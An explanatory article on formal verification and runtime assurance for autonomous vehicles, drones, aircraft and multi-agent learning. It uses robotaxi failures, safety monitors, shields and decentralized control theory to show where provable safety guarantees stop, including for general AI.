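After the blackout, Waymo began to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". The cars now use this central information to make more of the crossing decisions themselves. This should reduce requests for remote help when they are most likely to pile up. It also means fewer human checks in conditions where a car might misread a police officer's signals, and Waymo has not published a test of that risk. SFCTA adds that the company has given its hotline staff more training and created a system for sorting problems by urgency. Waymo would not tell the city when it would increase its capacity to respond.

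Flooding was a separate problem. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might slow down and then drive into standing water, and it tightened their weather limits. Later that month the Atlanta storm flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning. Waymo said that official alerts were only one of its inputs, but the sensors on the journalist's car did not make up for the late central warning, and the car drove into a flooded street at normal speed.

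On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). At least five cars still stopped in flooded streets. One passenger sat in an intersection for half an hour before remote operators got her car into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

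The five stranded cars and the 1,600 stoppages are not directly comparable, because the mayor counted immobilised cars, while the blackout figure includes every stop of two minutes or more. The flood also did not test the new instructions for dark signals.

Waymo acted earlier before the next storm. It paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the mayor about the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A pause keeps cars out of the way of ambulances, but the fleet scores zero on the resilience measure R while it carries nobody. Pausing in advance also depends on a forecast, and a burst water main can flood a street without warning. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked in May how a car would respond to such a flood.

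## What can a verified constraint guarantee?

All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but outsiders cannot easily check this. A formal proof gives stronger assurance, but it guarantees that a system will meet a constraint only if the model of the system is accurate and the proof's assumptions hold.

The model describes mathematically how the machine and its surroundings behave. The assumptions set bounds on values the model leaves open, such as the weakest braking or the slowest reaction. For the delivery van, a guarantee might be that it never hits a stationary obstacle if the brakes slow it by at least 6 m/s², the computer reacts within 0.1 seconds and the sensors detect every such obstacle in time.

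### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "the van never hits a stationary obstacle". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every parcel eventually reaches its address".

If the van breaks a safety property, it does so at a particular moment, and a recording up to that moment proves it. No recording can prove that the van has broken the liveness property that it will eventually deliver the parcel, because it might still do so tomorrow. If the company replaces "eventually" with "by 6 p.m.", the promise becomes a safety property in this technical sense, since a recording that ends at 6 p.m. can show the failure.

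A van can avoid hitting stationary obstacles by never leaving the depot, so designers also need liveness properties, which usually rest on stronger assumptions. The van can avoid hitting the removal lorry with its own brakes, but getting past may depend on the lorry's driver, the oncoming traffic or a reply from the control room. If a network partition may last indefinitely, no design can guarantee that the reply will arrive.

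### Checking every state of a model

Model checking is the most automatic of the main methods. A program works through every state that a model can reach and tests whether the property holds. If the property fails, the program prints a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

Iftikhar and Weyns (2012), in *A Case Study on Formal Verification of Self-Adaptive Behaviors*, checked a network of traffic cameras that has no control centre. Each camera watches one stretch of road. When a traffic jam extends across several stretches, the cameras there form a group, and one becomes the master and reports the jam. If the master fails, the others choose a new one. Two of the safety properties they checked were that the cameras are never all subordinates at once, because no camera would then report a jam, and that the system never reaches a deadlock, in which nothing more can happen.

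Both properties held. The checks took 1.2 and 7.2 seconds with six cameras, and 197 and 1,331 seconds with sixty, so ten times as many cameras took more than 160 times as long. Each camera has four basic states, so sixty cameras have up to 4⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁶. The checks were feasible because Iftikhar and Weyns fixed the sequence of jams and failures in advance, so their results cover only that sequence. When they let cameras fail at random in an unrestricted environment, the number of states became too large to check.

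A model checker tests the formula that engineers wrote, which may not express the property they meant. One of their published formulas for recovery requires that the statement "if camera 2 has failed, cameras 3 and 4 have formed a group" is eventually true on every run. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. The formula is therefore satisfied at the start, while camera 2 is still working, even if the cameras never recover from a later failure. Another of their formulas uses a stronger operator, which requires every failure of the stated kind to lead to a later recovery.

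### Proving that advice to pilots is safe

Theorem proving uses logical rules to derive the property from the model, with software checking each step. It can cover every possible speed and height because it doesn't list states one by one. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) mentions two earlier uses in aviation, one on an algorithm for resolving air traffic conflicts and one on curved collision-avoidance manoeuvres.

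A larger case is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed. It works on board, without equipment on the ground, and advises the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues published a proof about this advice. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the theorem in this form, with L here standing for the safe region:

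(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

From left to right, "init" is a set of simple starting conditions, and L means that the current advice is safe to follow from the current position without any further advice. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the following steps". In each cycle the system either issues new advice, which must pass the test ?L, or skips this step and keeps the old advice. The pilot then accelerates up or down ("acc") and both aircraft fly on ("motion"). The star allows any number of cycles, and "nocol" means no collision.

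The proof uses induction. L holds at the start, each cycle preserves it, and the aircraft cannot collide while it holds, so they stay apart however long they fly.

A simplified example shows what L involves. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height and have to pass at least 30 metres apart vertically. The system advises one pilot to climb at 7.5 m/s. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at 2.5 m/s², which takes 3 seconds and gains 11.25 metres. Climbing the remaining 18.75 metres takes another 2.5 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft are at least 10.5 seconds apart when the system issues it. With only 8 seconds left, they would pass 11.25 metres apart. A pilot who takes 7 seconds to react needs 12.5 seconds, so the theorem has to include an assumption about reaction time.

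Jeannin and colleagues then compared their safe regions with the advice given by the version of ACAS X under development at the time. They found counterexamples, in which the advice fell outside the region that the theorem had shown to be safe. These don't necessarily lead to collisions, because L requires the advice to be safe without later correction, and the real system can change its advice a few seconds later. But finding them lets engineers examine, before the system goes into service, encounters in which safety depends on that second piece of advice.

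The proof also depends on how the other aircraft may fly. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game between two independent players. The other aircraft may change course, and the proof must show that a safe response always exists.

### How far ahead must the van stop?

Reachability analysis calculates the set of states that a machine could reach from its present state under any commands and disturbances that the assumptions allow. If that set contains no bad state, the machine is safe for the period the calculation covers.

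Suppose the van's speed is between 14.5 and 15.5 m/s, its position is known to within a metre, and its acceleration stays between −6 and +2 m/s². After one second it must be between 10.5 and 17.5 metres ahead of its estimated starting position, so it can't have hit a wall 20 metres ahead. But it may already be going too fast to avoid that wall, so engineers also calculate backwards from the obstacle to find the states from which the van can still stop.

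For a stationary obstacle, this takes only two steps. Let v be the van's speed, t the time before braking begins and b the deceleration of the brakes. During the response time, the van travels v·t. It then slows evenly to a stop, which takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels another v²/(2b). The distance D to the obstacle must therefore satisfy

D ≥ v·t + v²/(2b)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the van travels 18.75 metres while braking at 6 m/s². If it reacts on board in 0.1 seconds, it needs 20.25 metres in total to stop. If the response takes 1 second because the order to brake comes from a control room, it needs 33.75 metres. To stop within 20.25 metres with the slower response, the van would have to drive at about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h).

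In the blocked-road example, the van waited 56 seconds for an operator's answer. At 15 m/s, it would travel 840 metres in that time before it began to brake. If the message might never arrive, the delay t has no upper limit, so no distance is enough.

A hard limit is therefore best enforced on board, even when the centre sets it. The company can decide centrally which value of b to assume, how much margin to add and how fast the vans may drive near schools. It can send the vans new values over a slow link because they don't change from one second to the next. Each van compares D with the required distance itself, many times a second, so the guarantee no longer depends on the link.

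### Barrier functions

The stopping rule sets when braking must begin, but it allows the van to drive at full speed until then and brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function limits the commands earlier and more gradually. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an introduction to the theory, covers uses such as making a robot walk on stepping stones.

Engineers first choose a safety margin h(x) that depends on the machine's state x. The margin is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The controller may then use only commands u that satisfy the barrier condition

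(∂h/∂x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α·h(x)

Here f(x) is how the state changes by itself, and g(x)·u is the change the command adds. ∂h/∂x is how much the margin changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which the margin changes. On the right, α is a positive number that limits how quickly the margin may shrink. The machine must approach the edge more slowly as its margin gets smaller. At the edge the right side is zero, so the margin cannot shrink at all. A margin that starts above zero therefore never falls below it.

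For the van, leaving out the reaction time, a suitable margin is the distance left after full braking:

h = D − v²/(2b)

The distance D shrinks at the rate v, and if the van's acceleration is a, the braking distance changes at the rate v·a/b. Substituting these into the barrier condition gives

a ≤ −b + α·b·h/v

The table gives this limit at a speed of 15 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second.

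| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 48.75 m | 30 m | +6 m/s², so hardly a restriction |
| 33.75 m | 15 m | 0, so the van may not speed up |
| 26.25 m | 7.5 m | −3 m/s², half braking |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s², full braking |

The limit never requires more than full braking, so the van can always comply with it. A poorly chosen margin would not guarantee this. If engineers used D alone, a van travelling at 15 m/s two metres from a wall would have a positive margin but be unable to stop before hitting the wall.

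### Runtime assurance

Proving a property of a whole driving program is usually impractical, especially when much of it is a neural network. With runtime assurance, engineers instead prove a property of a much smaller program that can overrule the driving program. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts as an unverified complex controller, a verified safety controller, and a verified decision module with a switch.

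In the van, the cycle might run like this every 0.1 seconds:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "keep going at 15 m/s".
2. The monitor predicts where the van will be and how fast it will be moving after one cycle of that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the van could still stop from there, using the stopping rule.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the motors and brakes.
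5. If it couldn't, the switch discards the command and the simple controller brakes.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses this switching rule as an equation. If the predicted next state is in the safe set, the machine uses the proposed command. Otherwise, it uses the backup command.

Suppose the van is 22 metres from an obstacle. After one more cycle at 15 m/s it will be 20.5 metres away, and the rule requires 20.25, so the monitor allows the command. The next cycle would take it to 19 metres, where braking could no longer be guaranteed to stop it in time, so the monitor rejects the command and the van brakes from 20.5 metres. The monitor has to switch to braking while recovery is still possible, well before the limit itself is broken.

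The guarantee follows by the same kind of induction as in ACAS X. The van starts in a state from which it can stop, the monitor allows only commands that lead to another such state, and braking also keeps the van in such a state. The argument depends on the monitor, the switch, the brakes and the measurement of D, but not on the quality of the complex controller, which could propose driving into a wall at every step without causing a crash.

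A more cautious proof leaves the van less freedom. If engineers could certify only 4 m/s² of braking, the monitor would step in at 29.6 metres instead of 20.25, even if the real brakes were better. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving a mobile robot several safety controllers and calculating the region from which it can recover in its current context. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults and when its complex controller had been trained to imitate examples.

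The simple backup controller doesn't need an advance proof if the monitor checks its plans during operation, as in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

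Simplex enforces safety properties, but a van can satisfy these without ever delivering anything if its monitor keeps stopping it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a command leaves the journey possible, for example whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. This is closer to a liveness property, which would guarantee that the van eventually delivers, but the check shows only that delivery remains possible.

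### A safety filter on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on a modified F-16 with a pilot on board. Exact reachability analysis was impractical because the computation it requires grows too fast with the number of variables. The van's stopping problem has two variables, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 points. The aircraft model had eight variables, so a grid with 100 values of each would have 10¹⁶ points.

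The software instead simulated a single backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's present state. If the turn stayed within the limits and ended safely, the present state was safe. The smallest margin in this simulation became h, and the software combined the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup command), where λ = e^(−βh)

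When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. When the margin falls to 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. β sets how late control shifts to the backup. Simplex switches abruptly, whereas this filter takes control and gives it back gradually.

In September 2024 the pilot flew 14 tests, trying to break the limits. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet despite attempts to cross both limits, and in the boundary tests it stayed out of the forbidden airspace. Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, but the measured load on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, the normal pull of gravity. For this limit, the software had simply capped the command. The guarantee was valid for the software's model of the aircraft, but that model represented the actuators too simply to predict the overshoot.

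The filter also began to intervene quite far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed while the pilot pushed against the limit. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. Fourteen tests are enough to show that the method can work on a real jet, but not to estimate how often it would fail.

### One central shield or several smaller ones?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. It needs safeguards both while it learns and afterwards. A shield is a filter that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a safety property. Designers compute the shield in advance from that property and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings.

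Penalties alone are a poor substitute for a verified constraint. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) raised the penalty for collisions between two simulated robots that learned independently. The robots took longer to reach their targets, and the higher penalty still couldn't guarantee that they would stop colliding. On two of the four maps, they learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty.

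ElSayed-Aly and colleagues then compared two kinds of shield. A central shield checked the moves of all the robots together and, if the combination was unsafe, changed as few of them as possible. The other kind used several smaller shields, each covering a block of three squares by three. A robot could cross into another block only if the shields for both blocks allowed it, and otherwise stayed where it was. Both arrangements prevented every collision. The table gives averages from the tests after training, for a learning method that takes account of the other robot only when necessary.

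| Map | Collisions without a shield | Steps without a shield | Steps with a central shield | Steps with several shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

The robots needed slightly more steps with several shields than with one, partly because of delays at the borders. On the MIT map, they also earned about half as much reward with several shields, 38 compared with 74. But the researchers could not calculate a central shield for more than two robots on these maps. With five possible moves each, two robots have 25 combinations of moves, four have 625 and ten have almost ten million. Smaller shields prevented all collisions among four agents in another simulated setting, where unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another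 during 20,000 training episodes.

These smaller shields still had to exchange information at the borders, so they would not work unchanged during a partition. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, removed the need for communication in a simulated line of cars. Each car observed only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. At first no suitable local shield existed, because a car can't stop the one behind from ramming it. They solved this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each unit's proof may rely on guarantees already established by other units' proofs. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that the car won't hit the one in front, the next car's proof assumes this, and so on up the line. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*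 (2017) had used similar contracts between the components of a control system.

For three cars, two of them controlled, a central shield took 78 minutes to calculate and a local one took 3 seconds. The researchers had to reduce the maximum distance between cars from 200 metres to 50 for this comparison, because at 200 metres the central calculation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. A local shield for 200 metres took 6.5 seconds to calculate, and the researchers reused it for nine controlled cars in a line of ten. The cars had no safety violations in the tests.

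Shields for agents that see only part of their surroundings have also worked in simulation. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the best-performing combinations had no collisions and still reached many of their targets. Some shields, however, do not rule out violations completely. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields with small risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 for a single agent on slippery ground beside lava, and a few violations still occurred during training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule, so good performance on a task is weak evidence of safety.

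Local shields can also be too cautious. Suppose two vans reach opposite ends of a bridge with room for one. Each can enter or wait, and the only unsafe outcome is both entering. A central shield can let either van go first. If each van instead has a local shield that must ensure safety whatever the other van does, both vans have to wait. This is safe, but neither van crosses, so liveness fails. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract example with the same structure. Its solution is a contract in which one agent promises to wait, so the other agent's shield can let that agent go.

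The designers check all the promises in a contract together before the agents start, and each agent then enforces its own part without a central controller. In one test, two agents stood on plates to hold doors open for a third, the runner, which always had to have a way back. An ordinary local shield kept the runner out because a door-holder might step off its plate. Once the door-holders had promised to stay until the runner reached the goal, the runner's shield could let it through.

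In three of the six test environments, including this one, ordinary local shields could not meet the chosen safety rule. In the other three, contracts raised the agents' reward closer to that of a centrally controlled team. To find a good contract in the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 candidates and certified up to 390. The guarantee covers contract changes only between episodes, when all the agents restart from a known state. A fleet on the road never restarts this way, so a company that wanted to change which van waits at the bridge would need a separate proof that the vans could switch safely while driving.

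## Where do verified guarantees stop?

A proof about the van applies to the real vehicle only while that vehicle matches the model, and it covers only the dangers that the engineers wrote into the property. Machines have already gone outside these limits, both in tests and in service, though not always with harmful results.

### When an assumption is false

The van's stopping rule assumes brakes that slow it by 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the rule requires 20.25 metres of clear road. If wet leaves halve the braking to 3 m/s², the van still travels 1.5 metres before it brakes, but its braking distance doubles from 18.75 to 37.5 metres, so it needs 39 metres in total. If it starts to react 20.25 metres from an obstacle, as the rule allows, it hits the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

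This crash involves no software error. The monitor calculates correctly in every cycle, and the proof is still valid. An investigator who checked only whether the van obeyed its rule would find that it did.

The simplest remedy is to assume weaker braking. If the rule assumed only 3 m/s², a van with 20.25 metres of clear road could drive at no more than 10.7 m/s (39 km/h), even on dry days. The company could allow higher speeds in good conditions by adjusting the assumed value. Each van could estimate its grip from how its wheels slip, and the control room could send the whole fleet a lower value on frosty mornings. But gentle braking reveals little about how a van would behave in an emergency stop, and a van may reach the first icy bend before anyone has lowered the value. All forty vans also share the same assumption, so one cold morning could invalidate the guarantee for the whole fleet.

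### A collision guarantee that depends on punctual messages

A false assumption does not make a crash certain. It only removes the proof that a crash is impossible, and what happens next depends on how much slack the design has. Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, give an unusually clear case. Their planner lets a group of drones choose their own paths, without a central computer, and each drone works as follows:

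1. It plans a new path that avoids every path it has received from the others, and checks it against any that arrived during the calculation.
2. It broadcasts the new path as a proposal, but keeps flying the old one.
3. For a fixed waiting time, called the delay check, it compares its proposal with every path that arrives.
4. If it finds a conflict, it drops the proposal and starts again. Otherwise it adopts the new path and tells the others.

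The drones are guaranteed not to collide if no message takes longer to arrive than the delay check lasts. Suppose the delay check lasts 50 milliseconds, and drone B publishes a proposed path shortly after drone A publishes a conflicting one. A's message arrives within 50 milliseconds, and B waits 50 milliseconds after publishing, so B learns of the conflict before it adopts its path. The full proof covers the twelve combinations of when one drone publishes and the other receives.

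The guarantee held in simulation. Ten drones swapped places across a circle 100 times at each of five added delays from 0 to 300 milliseconds, and they never collided. The delay check was always longer than the added delay. An older version of the planner, which assumes that messages arrive instantly, avoided collisions in 95% of runs with no added delay and in 70% at 300 milliseconds. In a separate test with moving obstacles and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the new planner avoided collisions in every run and the old one in 99%, but the extra safety slowed the drones down, with an average journey of 15.8 seconds under the new planner and 10.5 under the old.

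Kondo and colleagues then made twelve flights with real drones, which sent messages directly to one another over a mesh network with no central router. The guarantee required message delays to stay within the delay check of 50 milliseconds, but delays in one demonstration averaged 49.8 milliseconds and reached 483. Delays exceeded the limit about 25% of the time, so there was no guarantee for much of the flying. No drones collided, even in three flights where a hardware fault stopped one of the six drones from broadcasting its path, though it could still receive the others' paths.

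This is less surprising than it looks, because a late message matters only if it contains a conflicting path and arrives after the receiver has adopted its own, and most messages do not meet both conditions. The flights suggest that the planner gets worse gradually when messages are late. They are weak evidence that it is safe on such a network, because twelve short flights could easily miss a rare problem. Even if the chance of a collision were 20% per flight, twelve independent flights would all avoid one about 7% of the time.

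A longer delay check would restore the guarantee, but the drones would react more slowly. At 5.8 m/s, the highest speed in the tests, a drone flies 0.3 metres during a 50-millisecond check and 2.8 metres during a 483-millisecond check, and it cannot switch to its new path during that time. Lengthening the check does not help if a message never arrives, and Kondo and colleagues state that their planner does not handle complete losses. They describe a rival planner, AsyncBVC, that tolerates lost messages and needs no known bound on delay. However, its drones have less freedom in choosing paths, and its guarantee covers only separate points along each path.

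### The part that nobody checked

Guarantees also don't extend beyond the software that someone has analysed. The best-known case is NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 as an experiment, making its own plans and issuing commands to carry them out. Engineers had to resolve a fault in it from Earth in 1999. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes what NASA's analysts found on the ground and what they missed.

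In 1997 the analysts applied a model checker to part of the Executive, the component that issues commands. They spent 12 person-weeks condensing about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and the checker found five errors. One was in a background program that watched for changes on the spacecraft. The program checked for new events and, if there were none, went to sleep until the next signal. If an event happened between the check and the sleep, the program went to sleep anyway and missed it. The analysts suggested combining the check and the sleep into a single step that nothing could interrupt.

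Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning it did not shut down the ion engine when it should have, according to SpaceDaily, and that afternoon engineers halted the experiment with a command from the ground. Two of Remote Agent's processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same look-then-sleep error, in a different part of the software. More than 300 hours of testing had not revealed it, because it appeared only when two events happened in an unlikely order. The spacecraft was never in danger, and Remote Agent completed the rest of its objectives later that week. Engineers wrote a correction, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had had too little testing and the fault was unlikely to recur.

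It would be unfair to count this against model checking, because the 1997 work was meant to test the technology, not to approve the mission's software, and programmers wrote the faulty code after that work had ended. After the failure, analysts received the source code on a Friday without knowing where the error was, and by Sunday they had found the deadlock with a model checker. They had some help, since they knew that the fault involved communication between two processes, and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

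At 12 person-weeks per model, repeating the analysis after every code change would be far too slow for a company that updates its vehicles every month. To speed up modelling, Havelund and colleagues developed tools that translate programs into models automatically. Someone still has to simplify the program enough for the checker to handle, and the 1997 team acknowledged that its informal simplifications could have removed errors from the model.

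### Two vehicles and one tunnel

More checking would have caught the Remote Agent fault, but it does not help when the units lack the information a rule requires. Suppose vehicles A and B approach a one-lane tunnel from opposite ends. A central supervisor with a camera at each end can admit whichever arrives first and hold the other. If the vehicles have to decide for themselves, cannot communicate and know only their own movements, they cannot apply "first come, first served". They can follow a fixed rule, such as "only vehicles from A's end may use the tunnel", or take turns by the clock if their clocks are reliable. Without such a rule, both have to wait, like the vans at the one-lane bridge.

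In *Think globally, act locally*, Rudie and Wonham (1992) found the exact condition under which local supervisors can enforce a rule about the whole system. The rule must be controllable, meaning that it never requires preventing an event that no supervisor can prevent. It must also be co-observable. Komenda and Masopust (2015) explain in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* that this means whenever the next event would break the rule, at least one supervisor that can block the event must be able to tell that it should.

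To state this exactly, let s be a permitted sequence of events so far, and let e be a next event that would break the rule. Supervisor i knows only Pᵢ(s), which is the sequence s without the events that i cannot observe. The rule is co-observable if, for every such s and e, some supervisor i can block e and

there is no permitted sequence s′ with Pᵢ(s′) = Pᵢ(s) after which e is allowed.

In the tunnel example, s is "A has entered" and e is "B enters". Only B's supervisor can block e, and it does not observe A entering, so it cannot distinguish s from an empty tunnel. "First come, first served" allows B to enter only if the tunnel is empty, so the supervisor would have to both permit and forbid e on the same observations. The rule is therefore not co-observable. The rule "only vehicles from A's end" is co-observable because it always forbids B from entering, so B's supervisor can block e without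 knowing whether A has entered.

Co-observability depends on the sensors as well as the rule. If a lamp at each end lit up the instant a vehicle entered at the other, "first come, first served" would become co-observable. Komenda and Masopust apply this idea in a design method that adds messages between supervisors and then works out what each supervisor should do on its own. In their traffic example, local supervisors may have to close streets that lead to a blocked tunnel even though they observe no problem themselves.

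The outcome also depends on what a supervisor does by default when it cannot tell whether an event is allowed. In the version of the theory that Komenda and Masopust use, it permits the event. The system can then do everything the rule allows, but if the rule is not co-observable, it may also do things the rule forbids, as when both vehicles enter the tunnel. If supervisors block the event by default instead, neither vehicle enters.

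### Questions that no program can answer in general

The tunnel is simple enough to work out on paper. For a network of hundreds of junctions, engineers would like a program that determines from a description of the system whether suitable local supervisors exist. Such a program is possible if the only requirement is a safety rule, such as never allowing two vehicles in the tunnel. Komenda and Masopust note that the question becomes undecidable if the system must also never get stuck before completing its task, as when traffic must always be able to get through. This means that no program can answer the question correctly for every system.

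Problems that involve only observing a system can also be undecidable. In *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, Tripakis (2001) asked whether observers who each record some of the events can later tell if the system kept to a rule. A program can always answer this question for one observer, but no program can answer it in every case for two or more.

*Decentralized Observation Problems* (Tripakis) gives an example of how separate records can lose the order of events. One observer records only event a and the other only event b. If each event has happened once, the records are the same whichever came first. At the tunnel, an investigator with a log from each end would know that both vehicles had entered, but not which had broken the rule by entering second. Accurate timestamps would solve this, provided the clocks agree.

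*The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993) builds on Tsitsiklis's result that even a single supervisor with a partial view faces a computationally intractable problem in the general case. The central supervisor at the tunnel has an advantage because its cameras cover both ends, but if one camera fails, the supervisor may be no better informed than B's own.

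Arranging supervisors in layers does not avoid undecidability either. *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, by Miao, Komenda and colleagues, examines two conditions that engineers use to ensure that a simplified high-level view of a system is good enough for supervising it. Both are undecidable, even for systems with only five kinds of event.

These results rule out a method that works for every system, but engineers rarely need one. They can check the particular design they have chosen, or limit themselves to a class of systems for which a program can always find the answer.

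### Which messages can arrive late?

In *Distributed Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delay*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2012) start with local supervisors that work correctly when messages are instant, and ask whether the system would still behave correctly if certain messages could be delayed by any amount of time. A program can always answer this question for supervisors that engineers have already designed, but in one standard model it is undecidable whether suitable supervisors exist under unlimited delay.

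The test separates messages that need a fast channel from those that can use a slow one. Suppose A and B can now send each other "I have entered" and "I have left". If "I have entered" arrives late, B may drive into an occupied tunnel, so this message is delay-critical. "I have left" is delay-robust, because a late arrival only makes B wait longer than necessary.

A different protocol can remove the message that must arrive on time for safety. Suppose only the vehicle that holds a digital token may enter, and it sends the token to the other end after it has left the tunnel. A late token then delays vehicles without endangering them. But if the token is lost, no vehicle may enter until someone issues a new one, and they can do that safely only if they know the old one is gone.

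In the method of Zhang and colleagues, an event of a given kind cannot happen again until the receiver has acknowledged the previous message about it. Hou and Li (2023), in *Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays*, object that this slows the system down. They drop the restriction and also allow some messages to be lost. For this harder setting, they give conditions that hold exactly when suitable supervisors exist, and apply them to a production line with two robots.

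In return, Hou and Li have to assume that every message that does arrive takes no longer than a known time. This limit keeps the number of messages in transit finite, so a program can check every case. The drones' mesh network broke this kind of assumption a quarter of the time. Setting a very generous limit would not easily solve this, because allowing longer delays makes some tasks impossible. Tripakis (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication*, proved that such problems form an infinite hierarchy, in which supervisors that can manage with a given delay may fail when it is longer.

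### When every car is safe and the city is blocked

All of these methods check only properties that somebody has written down. A robotaxi that waits at a dark traffic light meets a requirement to avoid collisions, but well over a thousand such stoppages obstructed traffic in San Francisco in December 2025.

Cars can block one another indefinitely without any of them breaking a rule. Suppose four one-way streets form a ring around a city block, each full of cars that need to turn into the next. Every car follows the rule "do not enter a junction until there is room to leave it". The first car in each street waits for space in the next street, which is full because its own first car is also waiting. None of the cars will ever move, even though a proof that they never collide still holds.

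The same thing happened on a small scale with the drones, which deadlocked in about 1% of the simulations at the two shortest delays and in one of the mesh flights. Kondo and colleagues' guarantee covers only collisions, so these deadlocks do not contradict it.

A company can respond by adding properties for the fleet as a whole, such as "no car stands in a junction for more than two minutes" or "no street contains more than three stopped cars". These are harder to guarantee than a stopping distance. The time limit depends on other drivers, who may box the car in. The limit on stopped cars raises the tunnel problem, because a car that is about to stop cannot count those round the corner. The cars would have to signal to one another when they stop, or a central computer would have to count them and turn others away before they arrive. Either way, a guarantee about the city depends on communication,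 even if each car can meet its own guarantees without it.

Engineers can look for gaps in a specification by checking whether an obviously useless fleet would satisfy it. If cars that all stop dead in the street have every listed property, the specification is incomplete. This test takes little effort, and it would have exposed the gap in a specification that covered only collisions. It cannot reveal a danger that nobody has imagined, and verification gives no error when a property is missing from the list.

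### Could anyone guarantee that general AI is safe?

Some researchers want to extend guarantees of this kind from vehicles to AI systems that can do almost any intellectual task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

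The van already has all three on a small scale, in its equation for braking, its rule against hitting obstacles and its proof. Its world model needs only one number for the brakes, and even that number can be wrong. A model for an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company would have to cover human bodies, markets and the behaviour of people who may be trying to mislead the system. Only observation can show that such a model is accurate, because any proof starts by assuming the model.

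A short calculation shows how much this matters:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm occurs and the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

If the proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the total limit is still about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it.

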